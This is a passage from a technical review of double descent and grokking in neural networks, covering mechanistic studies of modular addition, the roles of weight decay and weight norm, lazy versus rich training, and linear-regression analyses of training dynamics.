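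*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports that networks sorting simulated particle collisions into four classes showed epoch-wise double descent when some classes were much more common than others, but not when the classes were balanced. The paper suggests that the imbalance changes how fast the network learns individual features. This is plausible but unproven, since the unbalanced dataset was also almost nine times as large.

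The complexity explanation is still in use. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes it in its related-work section, alongside the teacher-student theory of learning speeds. Davies and colleagues extended the idea of learning speeds to grokking.

### How a network fits wrong labels

The linear models explain how test error can fall while a model still fits noise, but not how a deep network stores wrong labels. To investigate this, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks, with two, four and six hidden layers, on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. They trained the deepest for 100,000 epochs and the others for a million, measuring the loss separately on correctly labeled and mislabeled images throughout.

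All three networks first learned the correct labels and only later the wrong ones. The deepest network learned mainly from correctly labeled images for about 100 epochs. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. After that, the test loss fell, even though the network's fit to the wrong labels continued to improve slightly. The two shallower networks eventually fitted the training data about as well but showed no double descent, so fitting all the labels does not guarantee a second descent.

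To see how the deepest network could do both, Kubo and colleagues examined its activations, the values its neurons compute for a given image. For each class, they averaged the activations over correctly labeled images and separately over mislabeled ones, for example over frogs labeled "frog" and over frogs labeled as something else. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages in each layer, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower otherwise.

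The similarity fell during training, especially in the layers closest to the output. In the deepest network, it began to fall at around 1,000 epochs, when the network started to fit the wrong labels quickly. This was well before the second descent. Test images that the network classified correctly had activations similar to those of correctly labeled training images, while misclassified test images looked more like mislabeled ones. Some of this is expected, because a network computes its answer from these activations. The network with four hidden layers separated the two groups about as well but had no second descent, so separation alone cannot explain the second descent either.

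Kubo and colleagues also found a single neuron in the second hidden layer of the deepest network whose activation grew to more than ten times the typical size in that layer. It began growing at about the same time as the second descent. The activation was large for every class, and its exact size depended on what the image actually showed rather than the label it was given. Researchers have reported similar large activations in language models.

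They suggest that this neuron helps compress the general patterns in the images into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to memorise the wrong labels. This would be benign overfitting, in which a model fits noise without harming its test accuracy. They argue that differences in learning speed alone cannot explain why a network that fits wrong labels perfectly generalises so well.

The evidence that the large activation plays a role is only correlational. Kubo and colleagues did not report removing the neuron to see whether the second descent disappeared. The two shallower networks also developed large activations near the end of training, but they showed no second descent.

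*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) provides further evidence that a network handles wrong labels differently at different points during training. It compares a network's accuracy with that of a linear probe, a new last layer fitted to the same internal representation. The probe did better on correct labels, which suggests that the network's last layer was using the representation poorly. The representation also seemed to get worse while test accuracy fell. As test accuracy recovered, wrong labels dominated the updates to the last layer. Without label noise, neither double descent nor these changes occurred.

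Both studies make the change that Shah found implausible somewhat more likely. A network may first fit wrong labels in a way that disrupts its general patterns, and later handle them more separately, mostly in its last layers. It would not need to forget the noise and memorise it again, because Kubo and colleagues found that the separation developed gradually while the network was still learning the wrong labels. But neither study shows that this separation causes the second descent, and the steadily rising variance that Heckel and Yilmaz measured suggests that the harm from noise does not simply disappear. Shah's objection therefore remains a problem for the complexity explanation, which gives no reason why further training should make memorised noise less harmful.

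## Why does a network that has memorised its data generalise later?

After a grokking network has memorised its training data, its weights keep changing even though its training accuracy has levelled off. Researchers who examined small networks during the long delay found that the networks develop the general rule gradually, well before test accuracy improves. They agree less about what drives this change, especially whether the weights have to shrink for it to happen.

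### How the rule develops inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums as training data and strong weight decay. The network soon fitted the training sums, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

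They then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It converts each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. This places the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, and the answer with the highest score wins. For the sum a + b, the score of c contains the term

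cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise. The network builds this term from the sines and cosines of the separate angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 and 112/113 of a turn is almost a full circle. The network therefore combined the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

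To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. When they instead removed the five frequencies from the network's last hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

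Knowing the five frequencies, they could go back and follow the rule through training with two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it shows how well the rule works alone. The excluded loss is the training loss without those frequencies, so it shows how well the network could do by memorising. Training went through three phases:

- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** The training loss and the excluded loss both fell, which means that the network fitted the training sums without the rule.
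- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was relying more and more on the rule, even for sums it had memorised, but the test loss stayed flat. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation.)
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The network lost what remained of its memorised answers, its weights shrank sharply, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

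The jump in test accuracy thus came after the network had largely learned the rule. The delay probably occurs because the memorising part of the network also produces meaningless scores for sums the network has never seen. These can outweigh the scores from the rule until weight decay has weakened the memorising part.

Researchers cannot use these measures to predict when a network will grok, because the five frequencies are only known once training has finished. The measures also apply only to this kind of task. Later research has kept the general picture. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages in two-layer networks, with weight decay removing the frequencies that are not part of the final solution. But the number of frequencies varies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025),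 the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used between three and eight, while simpler networks in other experiments used about half as many as there are numbers on the clock. Different training settings also produced different circuits.

### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

It is not obvious why a network should give up memorised answers that already fit its training data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it does so because the rule needs smaller weights. (Shah is the researcher who objected to the complexity explanation of epoch-wise double descent.)

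The usual loss never quite reaches zero, even when the network gets every training example right. If the right answer's score is 10 points above those of the other 112 answers, the loss is about 0.005. With a lead of 20 points, it is about 0.0000002. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, which generally takes larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights.

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If a network contains both a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one, training can lower the sum of the loss and the weight-decay penalty by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, which also raises test accuracy.

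For this to look like grokking, the generalising circuit must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which two fixed tables of answers compete, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training data. When the table that was correct everywhere was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell after a delay. When that table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

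The amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient, meaning which needs a smaller weight norm. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so its weight norm must grow with the dataset. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for a new example, so it doesn't need to change. With only a handful of examples, the memorising circuit should be more efficient. For a given task and network, there should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the generalising circuit is more efficient.

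Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorise. To get networks that relied almost entirely on the rule, they trained others on large datasets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the output came from the rule's frequencies. To produce scores of the same size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the number of training examples grew, but the generalising networks did not. The norms varied considerably between runs, perhaps because each run settled on different frequencies.

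The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed. If a network that has already generalised continues training on a dataset below the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution, and the network should return to it. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". They trained networks on all the sums until the networks reached 100% accuracy, then continued training on only a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining sums dropped sharply to almost zero.

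Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, but here the further training used only part of the original data. The theory also implies that the strength of weight decay should not affect where the drop occurs, because weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. The curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly, and several other tasks gave similar results. This is the best evidence for the efficiency argument, since ordinary forgetting gives no reason to expect either the sharp threshold or its independence from weight decay.

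Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. It would improve late in training, but only to a middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call "semi-grokking". They trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six clearly behaved this way. One reached 83% test accuracy.

Semi-grokking is weaker support for the theory, because the theory is also consistent with each network settling on a single circuit. Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking networks would have done the same with more training.

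They consider the explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits, in which case weight decay would only speed up the change. The theory also doesn't explain why generalising circuits take longer to learn, or why the delay grows so quickly as the dataset shrinks.

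### Fitting first and learning features later

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of the delay that doesn't depend on weight decay. In lazy training, the weights barely change, so the network behaves like linear regression on its random initial features. In rich training, the features adapt to the task. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits its training data lazily, with features poorly suited to the task, and only later learns better ones.

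Multiplying a network's output by a large number makes the network lazy. If the output is 100 times as large, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the labels, so the features hardly change. Large initial weights have a similar effect.

Kumar and colleagues analysed this in a network with one hidden layer. Its input x is a list of D random numbers, and the correct output is ½(β·x)², where β is a fixed list of weights. Each hidden neuron computes h, a weighted sum of the inputs, and then outputs h + (ε/2)h². If ε is small, the neurons are nearly linear, but the target is purely quadratic, so the initial features suit the task badly.

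The network first fitted the training data partly with a linear function of the inputs, which is useless on new data, and its test loss rose. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the neurons' weights began to line up with β, and the test loss fell. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn such a target, while one that learns its features needs only on the order of D. When D, the number of inputs, is 100, these are very roughly 10,000 and 100 examples. Grokking is possible between these two amounts, where the network has too few examples to generalise with its initial features but enough to learn better ones.

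The experiment used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weight norm increased as the network generalised. Worse initial features (a smaller ε) led to a longer delay but a lower final test loss, because the network had to learn features instead of relying on its initial ones.

Kumar and colleagues then tested both parts of their explanation. They could lengthen or eliminate the delay by changing only the scale of the output, both in a network trained on handwritten digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In another experiment, they kept the scale constant and varied how well the labels matched the initial features. The network generalised at once when the match was good, grokked when it was intermediate, and never generalised with the available data when it was very poor.

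These interventions are good evidence that slow feature learning can cause the delay. They don't conflict with the efficiency argument, which is about the solution a network eventually reaches when trained with weight decay. In modular addition, the five frequencies are the learned features. Kumar and colleagues suggest that what others describe as a memorising solution is the result of early lazy training. Researchers disagree about whether networks switch so cleanly from lazy training to feature learning, and the theory doesn't give a precise training time or dataset size at which generalisation should begin.

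The theory suggests that grokking is avoidable. *Position* (2025) describes it as a special case of poor initialisation and recommends starting with smaller weights, or scaling up the targets, so that the network learns features from the beginning.

### Do the weights have to shrink?

Before these results, the weight norm had seemed to be the main cause of the delay. Liu and colleagues trained networks with the norm held at different values and plotted the losses. The training loss curve was L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero above a certain norm. The test loss curve was U-shaped, with its minimum in a middle range that they call the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with too large a norm can therefore fit its training data at once but generalises only after weight decay has brought the norm down to this zone.

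If weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction γ at each step, their norm takes about ln(w₀/w₁)/γ steps to fall from its initial value w₀ to a suitable value w₁. A network that starts at twice the suitable norm needs about 690 steps if γ is 0.1%, and about 6,900 if γ is 0.01%. In experiments on modular addition, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay across roughly two orders of magnitude.

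Liu and colleagues also used this reasoning to produce and remove grokking. They produced it on handwritten digits by cutting the training set to 1,000 images and starting with unusually large weights. In a transformer learning modular addition, they largely removed it by holding the weight norm at 80% of its usual starting value throughout training.

Networks learning arithmetic tables grok even with ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the features. If the numbers have random representations, the later layers must learn on the order of p² separate cases for arithmetic on a clock with p numbers. With good representations, they need to learn only on the order of p. A starting weight norm that suits random representations is too large for good ones.

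*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows the role of the norm in a linear model with two weights, trained on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example. Starting from (−1, 1), fitting the example raises both weights equally, towards (0, 2), where the model would answer 10 for 3 + 5. Only weight decay can then change the difference between the weights, and it slowly moves them along the line of perfect fits to approximately (1, 1), where the model adds correctly. In the experiment, the model fitted its example within about ten steps but took a few hundred to generalise, and longer with weaker weight decay.

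The delay comes from the starting weights, since gradient descent from zero would have reached this minimum-norm solution directly. The example works because the minimum-norm solution generalises, which is not true of every task. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) studies a problem in which that solution only memorises, and concludes that the norm cannot be used as an indicator of grokking.

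Several experiments also contradict the idea that the norm has to fall. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and it grokked while its norm rose. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that other networks learning modular addition and subtraction also generalised with larger norms than they started with. In *Deep Grokking* (2024), the norm did fall, but it fell smoothly and followed largely the same path in networks that generalised very differently.

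Kumar and colleagues argue that a large starting norm delays generalisation mainly because it makes a network lazy. If so, other ways of making it lazy should also cause a delay, and their experiments with the output scale support this. They removed the delay, without changing the starting norm, in the handwritten-digit network where Liu and colleagues had produced grokking with large weights.

### Why weight decay often seems necessary

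Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation, which is puzzling if the weights do not have to shrink. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this failure to rounding errors. A network normally turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in the common 32-bit format, adding anything below about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves it unchanged.

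A wrong answer's term becomes this small relative to the right answer's when the right answer's score is about 16 points higher. If all the wrong answers' terms are too small to change the sum, the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The example's gradient with respect to the right answer's score is then zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

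Networks trained without weight decay on addition modulo 113 stayed at chance test accuracy when 40% of the sums were used as training data. With more data, they began to generalise but stopped when softmax collapse set in. Using 64-bit numbers in the softmax delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. When the exponential in the softmax was replaced with a function that grows much more slowly, networks grokked on three common tasks without any regularisation, even though their weight norms rose substantially.

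Prieto and colleagues also proposed a reason for the delay. Once every training answer is correct, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to multiply all the scores by a larger number, which doesn't change any answers. They found that weight updates after memorisation mostly scaled up the scores in this way. When they used a training algorithm that removes this scaling from each update, networks generalised quickly, without the long period of overfitting.

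Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the scores small enough for learning to continue. This explains why generalisation is held back better than it explains why the remaining updates lead to the rule. The ease of memorising also matters. When Prieto and colleagues replaced each number's separate symbol with a random 14-bit code, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

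Weight decay may also help a network keep the rule it has learned. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network without weight decay grokked but later lost its ability to generalise as its norm kept rising. With a small amount of weight decay, its test accuracy remained stable.

### Holding the norm fixed

Most of these studies leave open whether the weight norm affects grokking or only changes alongside it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the correlation is common but the direction of causation is unclear. Truong, Doan and colleagues tested this by holding the norm at chosen values in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a June 2026 preprint.

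They first trained two-layer networks normally on modular addition, with weight decay. For a given task and weight decay strength, the weight norm at grokking was nearly the same in every run, varying by only 1 to 2% as the amount of training data changed. They then repeated the training, but from a point after memorisation they rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm at r times this value. The weights could still change relative to one another.

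The networks grokked at every norm tested in the main experiment. The delay, however, depended strongly on r. With addition modulo 59 and a learning rate (the step size) of 0.001, the median time until test accuracy reached 90% was as follows:

| Norm relative to its usual value at grokking (r) | Training steps until grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

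Between r = 0.85 and r = 1.15, the delay grew approximately as exp(7.5r), so raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value roughly doubled the delay. The same exponent fitted the results for four clocks, each with between 41 and 71 numbers. At r = 1.30, the delay was shorter than this formula predicts.

These results conflict with the idea that a network must reach a particular norm before it can generalise. Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm usually seen at grokking is just the value that weight decay has brought it to by then. In their experiments at r = 1.30, no network grokked within 20,000 steps, so a run that stopped there would have suggested that a high norm prevents generalisation rather than delaying it.

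The norm seems unlikely to affect the delay here mainly by changing how large each update is relative to the weights. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, while raising r from 0.85 to 1.30 lengthened it almost nineteenfold. The result fits better with Kumar and colleagues' view that larger weights make a network lazier, although Truong and colleagues did not test whether laziness caused the delay.

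The effect was also much weaker in a transformer with LayerNorm, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard size, so making most of the weights larger barely changes the size of the output. In this transformer, holding the norm of any one group of weights high delayed grokking at most about twofold. In a similar transformer without LayerNorm, the pattern was exponential again, but with an exponent of about 15 instead of 7.5.

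On sparse parity, a task in which only a few bits of the input determine the label, holding the norm high had no effect beyond that of weaker weight decay. On modular addition, networks grokked faster at low norms, but stronger weight decay could equally explain this, so the clearest evidence for a separate effect of the norm is the longer delay at high norms. These results come from a single preprint on very small models, and Truong and colleagues do not derive the exponent theoretically.

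## How do the two phenomena differ?

This table compares typical cases of double descent and grokking:

| | Double descent | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers vary | Model size, training time or number of training samples | Usually training time |
| Test accuracy early in training, or in small models | Often well above chance | Near chance |
| Early improvement that is later lost | Yes, often large | Little or none |
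| Label noise | Usually necessary for a clear peak | Unnecessary, and large amounts hinder generalisation |
| When the late improvement begins | Around the interpolation threshold | Often long after the threshold |
| Effect of more weight decay | Lowers or removes the peak | Usually brings generalisation forward |

Several of these differences are matters of degree. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak in some networks without adding label noise. But Stephenson and Lee saw little or no epoch-wise double descent in ResNet-18 networks of half the standard width, at any noise level up to 10%.

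The delay also shrinks continuously as the training set grows, so no particular length of delay separates grokking from ordinary learning. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, grokking has no strict definition. Researchers consider a run more typical of grokking if the delay is longer, training performance is closer to perfect and the jump in test performance is more abrupt.

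The contrast is clearer with weight decay. Nakkiran and colleagues showed that the right amount can remove the peak in double descent, but in the ResNet-18 that Pezeshki and colleagues trained, an intermediate amount prevented the late improvement.

In grokking, weight decay usually has the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues trained one small network to imitate another, starting from weights twice the usual size. Without weight decay, the network did not generalise. It generalised late with a weight decay of 0.03 and much sooner with a weight decay of 1, although it took the same time to fit the training data.

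Davies and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results. In double descent, weight decay can stop a network from learning slow but useful features. They speculate that in grokking it mainly hinders memorisation, which lets the general solution develop sooner.

### Why grokking might be distinct

Power and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking that grokking might be distinct from double descent. First, the test loss began its second descent long after the training loss had first become very small, in some experiments tens of thousands of epochs later. Second, the test loss got worse before it improved, but they did not see test accuracy rise, fall and rise again.

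Davies and colleagues argue that both phenomena occur when a network learns the patterns that generalise best more slowly than others. On this view, a pattern learned very slowly produces a very long delay, so the long delay does not require a separate phenomenon. They answered the point about accuracy by looking more closely at the division experiment.

### One training run plotted three ways

They repeated the experiment on division modulo 97 and plotted a single run in three ways:

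- Test accuracy on an ordinary scale shows grokking, with a nearly flat line followed by a late rise.
- Test accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, shows a small double descent. Accuracy rises slightly, falls and then rises to its final level.
- Test loss shows a much more pronounced double descent.

The small early rise in accuracy comes from the network learning the easiest pattern in the table, that zero divided by any other number is zero. This pattern covers 96 equations, and about 48 of them are in the test set, which is half of the table. Guessing would get about 48 of the remaining 4,600 test equations right. The total matches the brief peak of 96 correct answers that Davies and colleagues observed.

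At this peak, the network gets about 2% of the test equations right, compared with 1% for guessing. The peak is almost invisible on a linear scale but clear on a logarithmic one.

Accuracy on the other equations then falls below chance, which is 1 in 97. Davies and colleagues think this is probably because the training answers are misleading about the test answers. No answer appears twice in the same row or column of the table, except in the row for zero. For example, 5 divided by 2 is 51, and no other division of 5 gives 51. A network that has memorised this equation may lean towards 51 when it sees 5 divided by another number, where 51 is always wrong.

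The experiment shows that test accuracy can rise and fall before grokking, which weakens one of the two reasons for treating grokking as distinct. But the early rise is tiny and probably depends on the task. In a table for addition modulo 97, even the row for zero contains every answer exactly once, so the network has no equally easy set of answers to learn first. Memorisation might still push accuracy below chance, but accuracy would rise little or not at all beforehand.

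### How the metric affects the name

Whether a run looks like grokking or double descent depends partly on the metric. If a network already gets almost every test example wrong, its accuracy can barely fall, but its test loss can still rise.

Kumar and colleagues compared accuracy and loss in a network learning modular addition. The network reached perfect training accuracy after about 2,000 epochs, when its training loss was around 0.06. Test accuracy caught up after 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, when the test loss fell below about the same value. The loss changed over a longer period than the accuracy curve showed.

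They therefore prefer to define grokking by the loss. On their definition, the training loss falls while the test loss stays level or rises, and the test loss falls only later. This is close to epoch-wise double descent without the first descent.

Measuring accuracy can also make an ordinary run look like grokking. In Liu and colleagues' imitation task, the outputs are numbers instead of classes, so they counted a prediction as correct if its error was below a threshold. Kumar and colleagues plotted one run of such a task with different thresholds. The run appeared to grok at some thresholds but not at others, although the training and test loss fell together throughout. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) likewise showed that a sharp rise in a linear model's accuracy can be an artefact of the accuracy measure.

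Suppose a prediction counts as correct when its error is within a fixed threshold, and test errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation that shrinks tenfold every 1,000 steps. When the standard deviation is 100 times the threshold, 0.8% of test predictions are correct. This share rises to 8% after 1,000 more steps, 68% after 2,000 and nearly 100% after 3,000. If training errors are always ten times smaller than test errors, training accuracy follows the same path 1,000 steps earlier. Test accuracy therefore jumps later than training accuracy, even though both errors shrink at the same constant rate.

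The networks that Nakkiran and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classify many test images correctly even when their test error peaks, so plotting the results with a different metric would not make the networks look as if they were guessing.

### Three senses of "the same phenomenon"

The claim that grokking and double descent are the same phenomenon could mean that they produce the same curve, that the same variable controls both, or that the same mechanism causes both. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

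In the three plots of the division run, the curves are similar in test loss but much less so in accuracy. Even a close match would be weak evidence of a common cause, because different processes can produce the same shape. In linear regression, for example, label noise can cause a peak as features are added, and two features learned at different speeds can cause one during training.

The timing of the late improvement and the effects of weight decay are mainly relevant to the choice of control variable, and one candidate is the weight norm. Liu and colleagues note that plotting test error against the weight norm instead of the number of parameters can turn a double descent curve into a single U. They found a similar U in networks that can grok, though they describe it as common but not universal.

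The six linear regression models in the earlier table roughly follow such a U. Here they are in order of their average squared weight norm:

| Features | Squared weight norm | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 1.26 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 110 | 3.69 | 2.87 |

The match is not exact. A model with 150 features would have a squared norm of 1.18, close to that of the model with 50, but about three times the error. The norm also does not determine whether a network groks, since Truong and colleagues' networks eventually grokked at every norm in their main experiment. The norm is therefore at best part of what controls both phenomena.

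It is harder to test whether the two phenomena share a mechanism, because this requires looking inside networks or intervening in their training. *Two Speeds of Learning* applies the same measurements to both phenomena. One is the critical dimension, which measures how well a network's internal representation separates the classes. It is roughly the smallest number of dimensions onto which one can randomly project the representation and still have at least an even chance of separating the classes with flat boundaries. A lower number means the classes are easier to separate.

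In networks learning modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, the critical dimension was already falling before test accuracy began to rise, and between 5 and 50% of its total drop on test data happened in that period. In an epoch-wise double descent run with label noise, the critical dimension rose while test accuracy fell. The representation was therefore improving before the late rise in accuracy in grokking but getting worse before it in double descent, which suggests that the mechanisms differ.

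But this difference does not always separate grokking from double descent. In Liu and colleagues' handwritten-digit example, the representation also got worse before test accuracy improved, as in the double descent run. *Two Speeds of Learning* classifies this example as spurious grokking, because the delay and the worsening representation both disappeared with normal starting weights and the full training set.

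Grokking may have more than one mechanism. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the change from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning. They based this partly on a transformer trained with weight decay, which left the lazy regime early and still grokked. Kubo and colleagues also see no consensus on the mechanism of double descent when the data contain wrong labels. Some cases of grokking and double descent might therefore share a mechanism while others do not.

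In their June 2026 preprint, Truong and colleagues also claim that the two transitions scale differently in time. In a linear model that learns several tasks, they describe epoch-wise double descent as a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state disappears when a parameter crosses a critical value. Just beyond that value, the system still stays near the former state for a time proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the distance from the critical value, so moving the parameter four times closer only doubles the time. In their experiments, the grokking delay rose much more steeply with the fixed weight norm.

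This comparison is not strong evidence that the phenomena are distinct, because the two times depend on different parameters. Truong and colleagues at one point place the phenomena in different universality classes, a term from physics for groups of transitions that scale in the same way. In their discussion, they limit the claim to a difference in mechanism because they tested only a small range of task sizes.

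## Can interpolation explain both?

Interpolation is one possible explanation for both grokking and double descent. Past the interpolation threshold, many settings of the weights fit the training data, and some predict new data much better than others. On this account, model size and training time influence which of these solutions a model reaches, so enlarging a model or training it longer can replace a bad solution with a good one.

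Linear regression allows a precise test of this idea, because a single formula covers both influences.

### The error along one direction

Suppose gradient descent takes extremely small steps, so that the weights change continuously over time t. (With step size η, one unit of time is 1/η steps.) As in the earlier analysis of model size, the training inputs split into perpendicular directions, each with its own singular value σ. For each direction, let μ = σ²/n. This is the average squared component of the n training inputs along that direction, and also an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n.

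Label noise shifts the best-fitting weight along each direction away from the true weight w\*. Training moves the current weight towards the best-fitting one at a speed proportional to μ and to the remaining gap, so after time t, a fraction exp(−μt) of the initial gap is left. If the weight starts at w₀ and the noise has variance s², the expected squared error of the weight is

exp(−2μt)(w₀ − w\*)² + (1 − exp(−μt))² · s²/(nμ)

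The first term is what remains of the starting error, and the second is the error from fitting noise. If new inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the excess test error is the sum of both terms over all directions. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derive the formula for weights that start at zero. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derive an averaged version for random starting weights.

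A small μ makes s²/(nμ) large, so noise does more harm, and makes exp(−μt) shrink slowly, so learning takes longer. For example, the table shows the squared error along this direction for n = 100 and μ = 0.01 in two cases. In one, the labels have no noise and the squared error starts at 1. In the other, the noise variance is 0.25 and the squared error starts at 0.01.

| Time | No noise, starting error 1 | Noise, starting error 0.01 |
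|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The same direction can thus make the test error fall or rise late in training, depending on the noise and the starting weight. The training error would barely change in either case. Without noise, an error in this weight adds μ times the square of that error to the mean squared training error, so the starting error of 1 adds only 0.01. A model can therefore fit its training data almost perfectly while its test error is still large.

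A single direction cannot cause double descent by itself, because its error can fall at first, but once it starts to rise it never falls again. For double descent to occur, noise along fast directions must raise the error before the model learns useful signal along slower ones, as in Heckel and Yilmaz's example with two features.

### How model size sets the speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz assumed far more samples than features, so their learning speeds depended only on the variance of each feature. When d, the number of features, is close to n, some directions are slow even if every feature has the same variance. For independent features with variance 1, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue approaches (1 − √(d/n))² as n and d grow together. With n = 100 and s² = 0.25, this limit gives the following approximate values for the slowest direction that the data constrain:

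| Features (d) | Smallest non-zero μ | Time to remove 99% of the starting error | Final error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.086 | 27 | 0.03 |
| 90 | 0.0026 | 870 | 0.95 |
| 110 | 0.0024 | 970 | 1.05 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 13 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

Learning is slowest near the interpolation threshold, where noise also raises test error the most. For example, if a model with 90 features starts from zero weights and the squared true weights sum to 1, its test error without noise falls from 1 to 0, although the last part of the fall takes a very long time. With noise, the test error first falls but eventually rises to an average of about 2.5, the value near the peak in the earlier calculation of test error by model size.

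The peak in model-wise double descent therefore also depends on training time. If training stops at time t, the weights along directions with μ much smaller than 1/t have hardly changed, so the model has not yet fitted the noise there. Ali and colleagues compared stopping at time t with ridge regression at a penalty of 1/t, scaled so that the penalty adds directly to μ. Along each direction, stopping keeps a share 1 − exp(−μt) of the fitted weight, while ridge regression keeps μt/(1 + μt). When μt = 1, these shares are 0.63 and 0.50. Ali and colleagues proved that if the weights start from zero, the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights for any training inputs.

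With the best stopping time and the best penalty, the excess error from early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that from ridge regression, on average over possible true weights. For the model with 90 features, the best ridge penalty gives an excess error of about 0.35, so the best stopping time should give at most about 0.43. Training indefinitely gives a much larger error of 2.5. This difference helps explain why early stopping usually removes the peak in neural networks too.

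Advani and Saxe found signs of the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks. Training too long did the most damage when the network's complexity matched the size of the training set, and less when the network was smaller or larger.

### A long delay without noise

Levi and colleagues used the noiseless case to study grokking. In their model, a linear "student" with random starting weights learns to imitate a linear "teacher", and the inputs are independent Gaussian variables. They solved for the training and test loss at every moment of training. In experiments with 1,000 inputs, the measured losses closely followed the solution, with no parameters adjusted to fit them.

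The delay in this model comes from the different weights that the two losses give to each direction. The test loss counts squared errors along all directions equally, while the training loss multiplies each by μ. Late in training, only the slowest direction still matters, and the test loss is about 1/μ times the training loss. Both then shrink in proportion to exp(−2μt), so the test loss reaches any given low level later than the training loss by approximately

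ln(1/μ)/(2μ)

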